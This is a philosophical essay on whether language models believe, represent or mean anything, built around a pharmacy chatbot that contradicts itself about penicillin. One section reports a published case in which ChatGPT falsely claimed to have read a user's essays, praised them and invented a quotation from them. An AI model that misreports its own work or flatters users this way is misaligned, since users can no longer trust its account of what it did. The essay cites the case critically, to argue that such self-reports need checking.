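# Ascribing Mental Representations to Machines: Belief, Shared Concepts and the Grasp of What a Claim Excludes

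## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and converse. Its sentences are mostly fluent and often true, and people readily say that it thinks or knows something, or has changed its mind, just as they do of other people. To ascribe a mental state, such as a belief, to a system is to say that the system has it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether any such ascription to a language model is literally correct. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the dispute and find an equally forceful dismissal of every claim that these systems understand, reason or believe. They trace much of the deadlock to unstated assumptions about meaning and mind.

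Suppose a customer with a penicillin allergy asks a pharmacy's chatbot (a language model that converses with users in a fairly constant character) about some tablets. The chatbot writes, "These tablets contain no penicillin-type antibiotic." Three turns later, it writes about the same tablets, "These tablets are amoxicillin." Amoxicillin is a penicillin-type antibiotic, so the two sentences cannot both be true. A reader with perfect English but no knowledge of pharmacology would miss the contradiction, because the phrase that the first sentence denies never appears in the second.

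The two sentences fit several different explanations. Perhaps something in the machine represented the tablets as amoxicillin all along, and the first sentence was a slip. Perhaps the customer typed in the name on the box between the two sentences, and the second is a correction that the chatbot didn't say it was making. Perhaps the chatbot uses "penicillin-type" only for drugs with "penicillin" in their names, in which case the sentences don't conflict. Or perhaps nothing inside the machine was ever about the tablets, and it just produced two likely strings of words. The customer has good reason to care which explanation is true, but she can't tell from the two sentences.

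### How a language model comes to write such sentences

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run text and code, often trillions of words, through a network. At each point, the network computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a model shown Tolstoy's "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" learns to favour "way". The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers therefore train it on sample prompts paired with good responses, then gather ratings of its own responses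 from people or other AI systems and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. Millière and Buckner note that the most advanced models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A pharmacy could then deploy the model as a chatbot, with standing instructions and perhaps a link to its stock database.

The model's weights are fixed by the time the customer arrives, and only the text changes. The model produces a token, adds it to the conversation so far, and takes the longer conversation as its next input. So when the chatbot wrote "These tablets are amoxicillin", its input would ordinarily have included its earlier sentence about penicillin. The clash probably didn't arise because the model lacked access to that sentence.

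The way a language model is trained does not settle whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the training gives some initial reason for suspicion, because it rewards plausible continuations, then responses that people like, and never puts direct pressure on the model to represent the world. But it is a mistake to infer from "pretraining minimises errors in next-token prediction" that "predicting tokens is all the system does". Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores post-training, which optimises for other things, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it doesn't follow that reproducing is all people do. A network might come to represent drugs and their ingredients because doing so helps it predict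 text about them. Finding out whether it does requires examining the trained model.

### Three questions about one sentence

We can ask whether the chatbot's first sentence, taken by itself, means something to the customer, whether anything in the machine represents the tablets, and whether the machine believes what it wrote. A yes to any one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

The question about the reader is the easiest. The customer knows English, and in English the sentence means that the tablets are free of a certain class of antibiotic. This is its public meaning, which is what a sentence means in the language regardless of who or what produced it. Philosophers dispute how far a machine's output has such meaning in its own right, but the customer can draw information or misinformation from it, just as she could from a printed label, and nobody thinks the label has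 a view about the tablets. Goldstein and Levinstein use a different case to show that whether a speaker's words have meaning has little to do with whether the speaker has a mind. They describe a person with ordinary beliefs and desires who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is open to question, but the answer has no bearing on whether the person has a mind.

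Whether anything in the machine represents the tablets is a question about its internal states. A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and helps to guide what the system does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mental representation gives the example of an approaching cab, which you can hail or avoid because something in you stands for it. The same entry uses tree rings to show why correlation alone is a doubtful case of representation. The rings correlate with the tree's age, and an onlooker can read the age from them, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. A white wall under a hidden red bulb could not fool anyone, because the state it caused would mean "red wall, or white wall in red light".

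A representation's content is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being. The content determines when the representation is true or accurate. It can be a whole claim, such as that the tablets are amoxicillin, or part of a claim, such as amoxicillin. There are rival theories of how a state comes to have one content rather than another. In the chatbot, the candidate would be a pattern of network activity that represents the tablets as free of penicillin-type antibiotics, is mistaken if they are amoxicillin, and influences which words come next.

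Belief requires more than representation, because a belief represents something as true and guides inference, speech and action accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* sets out a representational theory on which believing that Elvis is dead means being suitably related to a representation with that content, and desiring that he be dead means being related to the same content in another way. So if the customer asks whether the tablets are amoxicillin, a network could contain a representation with that content just from the question, without believing that they are.

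*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, likewise starts from the idea that to believe something is to regard it as true. It then describes the role that most theorists assign to belief. Evidence typically produces and revises a belief. The belief disposes the believer to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true, and she treats it as settled when she reasons. If the chatbot believed its first sentence, one would also expect it to leave the penicillin warning out of its advice and to treat a later discovery that the tablets are amoxicillin as a sign that something has gone wrong. Some philosophers would drop the inner state from the definition and say that believing is just having a stable pattern of this sort, whatever underlies it.

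Researchers still debate whether having internal representations is enough for having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations but leave open whether they have beliefs, mainly because small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers. Their evidence comes from systems that are now old, but the distinction between representation and belief doesn't depend on that evidence.

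The chatbot's output looks very much like an assertion, so that term needs defining too. To assert something is to put it forward as true and so become answerable for it. Assertions resemble beliefs in that the way the world is makes them true or false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* observes. But people can believe something without asserting it, and liars assert what they do not believe. The chatbot's sentence has the grammatical form of an assertion. It is harder to say whether the machine or the pharmacy has asserted anything, or whether nobody has, so "wrote" is the safer verb for now.

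### What a careful user would want to know

Here, an assurance is evidence that would entitle us to make a given ascription, beyond the fact that the output reads well. The customer with the allergy could use three assurances: that the model believes what it says, that it means the same thing by "penicillin" as she does, and that it grasps that its first claim excludes its second.

The first idea is belief, which is the one people most often take for granted. We explain and predict one another's behavior largely by our beliefs and desires. This works because a belief affects many of the things a person says and does. A pharmacist who believes that the tablets are free of penicillin will say so, hand them to an allergic customer, and look surprised at the word "amoxicillin" on the box. If the chatbot writes that the tablets are free of penicillin without believing it, the sentence may be a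 poor guide even to what the chatbot writes next. Belief does not guarantee truth, since a sincere pharmacist can misread a box, and a chatbot that believed every word it wrote could be wrong about the tablets.

The model needs the right concept to mean what the customer means by "penicillin". A concept is a reusable component of thought, such as PENICILLIN, that can combine with others in many thoughts (the capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the word or the drug). Shea (2024) explains in *Concepts* that we use a concept of birds and a concept of flying to think that birds fly. He adds that concepts store what we learn about the things they apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts and treats this as relatively uncontroversial, though what sort of thing a concept is remains much debated.

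Reuse suggests a rough test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists think a system has concepts if its abilities recombine: a system that can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also represent that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Suppose a chatbot could represent the tablets as amoxicillin and a bottle of syrup as ibuprofen, but could not represent the syrup as amoxicillin. We would suspect that it had stock phrases instead of concepts. However, passing the test shows only that a system has some concepts, not which ones. A machine could pass and still attach to the words "penicillin-type" a concept that left out amoxicillin. Its first sentence would then be true in its own usage, but the customer would be in just as much danger.

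The remaining assurance concerns the pair of sentences. They are materially incompatible, meaning that they conflict because of their subject matter and not because of a word such as "not". The form of the words is enough to show that "These tablets are amoxicillin" conflicts with "These tablets are not amoxicillin", but seeing the conflict in the chatbot's pair requires knowing that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The customer needs the chatbot to apply this knowledge without a prompt, so that after writing the first sentence it either does not write the second or writes it with a retraction. Stating the fact when asked would not be enough, because a system might do that and still write both sentences, just as people can recite a rule yet fail to apply it when it matters.

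The customer cannot safely infer from the clash that the chatbot believes neither sentence, because people hold conflicting beliefs too. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a family of theories on which a mind stores its beliefs in separate fragments, so a change to one belief may not change others that are logically connected to it. A patient might sincerely believe that she must avoid all penicillins and also that the amoxicillin in her cupboard is safe for her, because she has never considered the two beliefs together. So it is possible to believe a claim without grasping what it excludes, at least on a particular occasion. That grasp depends more closely on shared concepts. If "penicillin-type" as the machine uses it does not cover amoxicillin, its two claims do not conflict, and there is no conflict for it to grasp.

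### Consciousness

None of these questions is about whether the chatbot is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be it. Millière and Buckner discuss consciousness only after meaning, representation, belief and reasoning. They report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but their treatment of the other topics does not depend on that consensus. Most positions in this debate also leave consciousness aside and define representation and belief by what a state does: what information it carries, how it can be in error and what it causes. Even in people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, having a belief does not require actively reflecting on it, and an adult can think about only a few of their vast number of beliefs at once.

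Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, a view described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hold that mental states represent because they are conscious. If they are right, an unconscious machine represents nothing, even if its internal states guide its output in sophisticated ways, and it has no beliefs or concepts. Shea describes concepts as elements of "deliberate conscious thoughts", so anyone who applies his description to machines has to drop the word "conscious" or defend its use. Goldstein and Levinstein set aside theories that base representation on basic facts about experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could satisfy them.

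## Why meaningful words are weak evidence of thought

The customer in the pharmacy understands the chatbot's sentence as soon as she reads it, and she may well assume that whatever wrote it understood it too. There is a short argument against this assumption. Readers interpret any string of words they recognise, whatever produced it. Systems that have no thoughts about a subject can produce text about it that readers can interpret. So the fact that we can interpret a text does not show that its producer had thoughts about its subject. (A thought, here, is any mental representation or belief.)

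One thoughtless producer of readable text is enough for the conclusion to follow. The premise about readers explains why the assumption is so tempting anyway. But a single counterexample doesn't make evidence weak. Smoke sometimes occurs without fire, and it is still good evidence of fire. Bayes' theorem gives the comparison that matters:

P(T | E) / P(not-T | E) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)]

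T is the claim that the producer has thoughts about the subject, and E is the fact that its text reads as meaningful. The last fraction measures how strongly E supports T. For most of history it was very large, because almost nothing without thoughts could produce a coherent paragraph. Language models may have shrunk it, because developers train them to produce text that reads well. If that training can make a thoughtless network fluent, then a chatbot would be fluent with or without thoughts, and its fluency is weak evidence that it has them. Whether training can do this is disputed, and some of the well-known cases of thoughtless text are much more relevant to the question than others.

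### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program searched each input for keywords. A keyword triggered a rule for taking the sentence apart, and a linked rule assembled a reply.

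In its best-known version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Bonard describes its tricks in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* The word "mother" triggered a stock response, such as a request to hear more about the user's family. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" and printed "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it returned to something the user had typed earlier. The therapist's role hid the program's lack of knowledge, since a therapist who answers a story about boats with "Tell me more about boats" does not seem ignorant of boats.

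Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976, in a passage Bonard quotes, that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a conversational program with far more than it has is now called the ELIZA effect.

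ELIZA is a real machine that supports both premises. The best reply is that it produced little text of its own. Nearly everything it printed was either the user's own words rearranged or a line Weizenbaum had written in advance, so the words came from people who could think. ELIZA managed a few minutes of therapeutic prompting without thought, but this does not show that a program could explain a drug interaction without it. We also know that ELIZA lacked understanding because people read its code, and Bonard points out that nobody can settle the question for a large neural network that way.

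### Block's table and Searle's room

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse on any subject as well as its programmers could. The programmers list every conversation of a fixed length, say an hour, in which one side's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Because the machine only looks things up, Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster.

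Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. If a judge had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, after twenty turns the table would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument still works, because he was attacking the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to converse sensibly, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to refute that. But a machine nobody could build doesn't make it any more probable that the fluent text in front of us came from something thoughtless.

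The size of Block's table gives the other side an argument. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to predict the rest. He thinks that way has to involve meaning. He is right that models need another method, and this distinguishes them from Block's table. His claim that the method must involve meaning is less secure. A model could rely on shallow regularities, which take more than looking up replies but less than grasping a subject, and Søgaard himself grants that models may pick up spurious correlations. Block's example still shows that two systems can produce the same conversation by such different means that we would credit only one of them with thought.

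John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), puts a person in the place of a computer. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules, and passes back characters that native speakers read as excellent answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

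The standard reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system. No single brain cell understands English either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two sets of thoughts, only one of which he could report in English. Neither side has a decisive argument. Søgaard adds that Searle's argument needs the premise that syntax, the patterning of symbols, is never sufficient for meaning, and he treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

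The Chinese room is a poor example of something that produces text without thought, because whether the room as a whole thinks is disputed. It does establish the narrower point that the part of a system that carries out the rules need not understand what the symbols are about. The fact that a machine's processor only does arithmetic is therefore not evidence for or against the machine's understanding.

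### The ant and the octopus

Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and does not intend to draw anything. Putnam concluded that the line does not depict Churchill, so looking like something is not enough to represent it. The same is true of words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines the ant tracing the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" and holds that this would not be a meaningful use of the sentence.

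The obvious difference between the ant and a chatbot is that the ant was lucky. Its next trail will be a scribble, but a chatbot that answers one question in good English will answer the next thousand in good English too, and there must be an explanation for that consistency. The ant example shows that what a mark means depends on how it was made as well as on its shape. Several philosophers who think chatbot sentences are meaningful start from the same principle.

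In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a case in which meaningful replies come from statistics rather than luck. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, write to each other by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one speaker will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk, and when the remaining speaker describes a catapult she has made from coconuts, a few words of vague praise are enough. But when a bear attacks her and she asks what she can make from some sticks to defend herself, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of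 language, that is, on marks without the things and purposes they connect to, has no way to learn meaning.

The story contains a prediction and a principle. The prediction was that such a system would fail once a situation was new enough, and it has not held up well. Chatbots built on text prediction now give useful practical advice on situations nobody has written about before. They also have advantages the octopus lacked: far more text, human feedback and, in many cases, images.

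The principle is harder to assess. Bender and Koller could say that even an octopus that gave good advice about bears would only be producing marks that happen to help. Grindrod objects to the inference that a system trained only on the distribution of words has information only about that distribution. Statistical analysis often recovers hidden variables that explain a pattern. In an early system that represented words as points in a space, for example, the direction and distance from "man" to "woman" were roughly the same as from "king" to "queen", though nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. This falls short of knowing what a queen is, but it does mean that we cannot determine what a network has learned simply by looking at a description of its training data.

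The octopus also shows that "thoughtless", in this argument, need only mean having no thoughts about the topic being discussed. The octopus has a mind, since it plans, deceives and does statistics, but it has no thoughts about coconuts, and its small talk about them is still perfectly readable.

### Whether the chatbot's sentences mean anything

Everyone agrees that the English sentence "These tablets contain no penicillin-type antibiotic" has a public meaning. The dispute is about whether the chatbot, in producing those words, has produced a meaningful use of that sentence, or only something that looks like one, as the ant did. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

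1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if the speaker has communicative intentions, that is, intentions to affect an audience's thoughts in a way the audience can recognise.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, keep the second and third claims and give up the first. Their case for intentions begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she nevertheless said something false. If so, what her word meant depended on her intention, even though her audience had adopted a true reading. They then generalise the point, since any set of marks could belong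 to endlessly many possible languages, and even within English a "boot" is footwear in Toronto and part of a car in London. Something has to tie a speaker's words to one set of conventions, and they argue that only the speaker's attitudes can do it.

They think the intention to follow conventions can be implicit. Sita need not consciously resolve to follow them each time she speaks, as long as her concept of the animal explains her use of the word. They argue that language models lack even an implicit intention of this kind. The software that cuts text into tokens picks out frequent strings of characters, not units of meaning. The same kind of network can process protein sequences, and nothing marks the network's numbers as language. And since training rewards predicting tokens, any implicit intentions the model had would be intentions to predict tokens.

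Parts of this are weak. The last step comes close to the redescription fallacy, since it infers the model's intentions from its training objective. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat is meant, which is true only at the point of input. As Stone and Stojnić explain, a modern network then computes a new representation of each word from its context. Training moves its representation of "racket" towards one region when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and towards another when the nearby words are ones like "din" and "banging". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that any set of numbers allows many interpretations, but that is a general puzzle about representation that applies to brains too.

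If chatbot output is meaningless, we need to explain why people learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give it "ersatz meaning". Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words, pick the reading that would make them relevant and informative, and often end up with a true belief. If someone asks a chatbot for a flying mammal and it writes "bat", readers take the word to mean the animal because the other meaning wouldn't answer the question. On this account, the pharmacy's customer does all the interpreting herself.

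### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić instead reject the second claim, for people as well as machines. Someone trying to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "rats". She didn't intend the word "rats" to mean anything, but what she said is false, and it would lose her the point in a trivia contest. In another example, a doctor points at a room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The patients have swapped rooms and the doctor's watch has stopped. The nurse who treats the wrong woman at the wrong time can fairly say that he followed the instruction. In both cases the words had a meaning that the speaker didn't intend.

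Stone and Stojnić hold that words are meaningful because a process selected them as items of a language, they have the right causal history, running back through other users to whoever coined them, and they fit into a conversation by its conventional rules. None of this requires a mind. A chess program's output counts as moves in chess even though the program has no intention of following the rules. Stone and Stojnić accept that, on this view, it takes little for words to be meaningful. They imagine a mindless bot that retrieves passages from a body of text and stitches them together with simple paraphrasing, and they count its output as meaningful English.

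The hard cases for them are words such as "these" and "she", which seem to refer to whatever the speaker has in mind. They reply that conventions of discourse fix the reference here too, and they cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". The sensible reading, on which Bush worships Thatcher, hardly comes to mind, even if the speaker explains that she intended it. If pronouns simply referred to whoever the speaker intended, the sentence should sound fine. This is good evidence that some conventions override intentions, but many philosophers of language would reject the much stronger claim that conventions settle every such case.

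Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument about slips of the tongue. Their theory can also explain the case of Sita and the bat, because she selected the word for the animal, which is enough to make her sentence false whatever she intended to communicate.

### The essays that ChatGPT did not read

Their main example is a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She wanted help choosing which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT offered to pick the strongest, and when she asked how it would know, it wrote that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the piece "stunning". Later she grew suspicious and asked whether it was reading the essays. It wrote that it was reading every word and produced a line about Instagram that it said had stuck with it, but the line was not in her essay. According to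 Stone and Stojnić, the system had not retrieved any of the texts. Its apology also falsely implied that it had read the pieces hosted on another site.

We would naturally call ChatGPT's statement about reading every word false, and Stone and Stojnić point out that only something meaningful can be false. Other common criticisms of chatbots also depend on their words being meaningful, as much as enthusiasts' claims do. We cannot say that a chatbot made up a quotation, or that it put flattering a user ahead of accuracy, unless its words are about the quotation or the user.

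This consideration is strong, but it is not a proof. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the statement is false on the meaning we pretend it has, much as we can say what is true in a story without believing it. Stone and Stojnić consider a similar strategy, which they find in Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". It says only that such texts tend to mislead readers. Stone and Stojnić find this cumbersome, and they worry that it would extend to people, whose words would also mean only what listeners made of them. The worry has some force, because a misdirected text message from the doctor to the nurse would then be as meaningless as the ant's trail.

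The exchange dates from early 2025, and Stone and Stojnić present its faults as typical of chatbots at that time. The argument doesn't depend on how common such episodes are now. ChatGPT produced a detailed first-person account of reading, including its impressions of particular lines, although it had read nothing. If a chatbot can describe a mental activity this fluently without performing it, then its statements about what it has read, noticed or understood need to be checked against something other than more of its statements.

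### Other routes to meaning and reference

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) starts from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose all Lucy has heard about the mathematician Peano is an unreliable web page's claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. When she repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model's training text likewise consists of words with histories of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke, who did most to establish this picture of names, also held that this intention is necessary. In his example,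 someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Whether deferring to a community could also give a model our concepts is a separate question.

A photocopy of a page means what the page means, though the copier intends nothing. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) extends this point to new sentences. If a program took "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaced the name with another from its data, the result, "Plato was born in 1564", would be false but meaningful. The words inherit their meanings from the originals, and the sentence as a whole is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. A program that picked words at random might print the same sentence, but only by chance, as wind might blow sand into letters. Language models pass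 a rough test for this kind of reliability, since they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model would learn the same weights and produce the same strings if English words had the same grammar but very different meanings. They conclude that it cannot be sensitive to whether its text is intelligible. But they apply a weaker standard to photocopiers. They accept that photocopies are meaningful, even though a photocopier would also print the same shapes if the words on the page had meant something else.

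Lederman and Mahowald raise a more serious difficulty for their own view. They asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference from the training text, where nobody uses it for him. One explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name for Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think no intention is necessary. They say that if a friend tried to describe the politician Paul Barras, muddled the facts and produced the same description, the text would still be about Robespierre.

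Grindrod argues that a language model's words are meaningful, but that next-token training does not plausibly give the model mental states about the world. These claims are compatible because the words already had their meanings before the model existed. He borrows from Gareth Evans a distinction between people who produce a naming practice, because they can meet the thing named and add to what the community knows about it, and people who only consume it. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle". A language model is a consumer of every name it uses, so it would use "amoxicillin" meaningfully while depending on chemists and pharmacists to maintain the word's connection to the drug. Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan's theory that a word is meaningful because its past usefulness to speakers and hearers helps explain why someone or something has now reproduced it. A model's words meet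 this condition, but the ant's do not.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than other defenders of chatbot meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argued that a system's term can refer to whatever is the dominant source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that this theory has trouble with common names, since a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever reject the third claim outright. They hold, as Stone and Stojnić report, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows, believes and desires things, and they base much of their case on how reliably people make sense of chatbots by treating them as agents. The ELIZA effect is a reason to be careful with that kind of evidence, though Cappelen and Dever can fairly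 answer that treating ELIZA as an agent soon stops helping people make sense of it.

### What the customer can conclude

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the customer learns nothing about the chatbot's beliefs or concepts from the sentence about the tablets, because she supplied its meaning herself.

If Stone and Stojnić are right, she can say that "penicillin-type" has its ordinary English meaning, which covers amoxicillin. So if the tablets are amoxicillin, the first sentence is false, even if some internal classification in the machine leaves amoxicillin out. The two sentences do contradict each other, but that is a fact about English and pharmacology, and it would hold even if the mindless stitching bot had written both. It doesn't show that the machine believed either sentence, that it shares her concept of penicillin, or that anything in it registered the contradiction. The same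 holds on the accounts of Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald, and Grindrod, since each traces meaning or reference to the history of the words.

Only Cappelen and Dever's later view would let her conclude that the chatbot has beliefs, and they argue for those beliefs directly instead of inferring them from the fact that its words mean something. Even then, she would not know whether the chatbot believed this sentence. To find out, she would need different evidence, either from how the system behaves when the questions and the stakes change or from what goes on inside it.

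## When we are entitled to ascribe a mental state

Suppose the customer wants to say that the chatbot believes these tablets contain no penicillin. She ought to have adequate evidence before she says so, just as she ought to before saying that a car has a flat battery. A different rule applies to the belief itself, which is defective if the tablets are amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, however sensibly the believer arrived at it. A believer who sees "amoxicillin" on the box ought to give it up. The philosopher Bernard Williams expressed this by saying that beliefs aim at truth. By contrast, a desire for penicillin-free tablets isn't defective just because the pharmacy has none.

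Philosophers call both rules normative because both concern what ought to happen, so they are easy to confuse. When a printed label is false, the manufacturer has the duty to correct it. If the chatbot has beliefs, it violates the standard for believers by keeping its first claim after writing "amoxicillin". If it has none, the product is faulty and the pharmacy ought to fix it. So a person who complains that the chatbot ought to have changed its mind is already ascribing beliefs to it, and still needs to give evidence that it has them.

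The two rules are related. People often hold on to false beliefs, so a system's failure to revise one falsehood doesn't show that it never believed it. But if a system's behavior never responded to evidence, we would have no reason to call any of its states beliefs. Several philosophers therefore use the standard for believers to decide when to ascribe belief, and count a system as a believer if it does roughly what a believer should.

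### Prediction, rationality and charity

Daniel Dennett's version of this test is the best known. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he pointed out that we can predict a thing from its physics, from its design (an alarm clock will ring at the time we set), or by treating it as an agent, which is the intentional stance. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita quotes Dennett's method for taking this stance. We decide to treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way. His view is a form of interpretivism, the view that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it, given one's behaviour.

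If the pharmacy's chatbot is meant to inform customers and can read a stock database that lists the tablets as amoxicillin, then it ought to believe that they are amoxicillin, and we would predict that it will warn the customer. The prediction failed this time, but that matters much less if similar predictions succeed across thousands of other conversations.

The usual objection to Dennett's test is that it is too easy to pass. DeVita objects that, by this test, the computer Deep Blue knows chess and a robot vacuum wants clean floors. Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs to simple systems, but he excluded objects such as lecterns. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the right place, but we would learn nothing new about the lectern. Others accept that beliefs are common. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs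 that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretivist theory, and that on many such theories simpler systems that produce no language have them too. It distinguishes pure interpretivism, on which being interpretable is enough, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. An added condition could exclude Block's lookup-table machine, for example, but then behaviour alone would no longer settle whether a system has beliefs and desires.

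Language models also pose a problem that vacuums don't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the intentional stance is often useful for these models but can be much harder to apply to them than to people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user mentions that she is writing a play about a careless pharmacist, and the chatbot then calls the tablets safe, it may have changed its belief or started writing the play.

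The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues that predictability is not enough in any case. We can make sense of any behaviour at all by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. Perhaps the chatbot wrote its two sentences because it wanted to test the customer's knowledge of antibiotics. To rule out such stories we need some account of what a rational agent in that position ought to believe, and Wilder sees no way around this. Decision theory offers a precise one. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among actions are consistent enough, the agent must act as if it had a probability P for each possible state of the world s and a utility u for each outcome. In the simplest case, it prefers action f to action g exactly when

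Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) > Σₛ P(s) · u(g(s))

We can then call P the agent's beliefs. For example, s might be "the tablets contain penicillin" or "they don't", and the actions might be recommending or withholding the tablets.

Wilder describes a test that he and his student Khurram Yamin derived from this picture. A belief should sum up everything the agent knows about the thing in question. So once we know what the agent believes, learning the true state of the world should not improve our predictions of what it does:

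P(action | belief, true state) = P(action | belief)

If the chatbot's advice depended on what was really in the box in a way that its supposed belief didn't explain, we would have ascribed the wrong belief. Wilder reports that language models, especially strong ones, come close to meeting such conditions, though only in simple tasks with one unknown fact and a short list of actions. He adds that it is unclear what the beliefs belong to. Candidates include the base model, the model with its standing instructions, and the model with an entire conversation. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives opposite answers in two conversations, it matters whether we are interpreting one inconsistent believer or two consistent ones.

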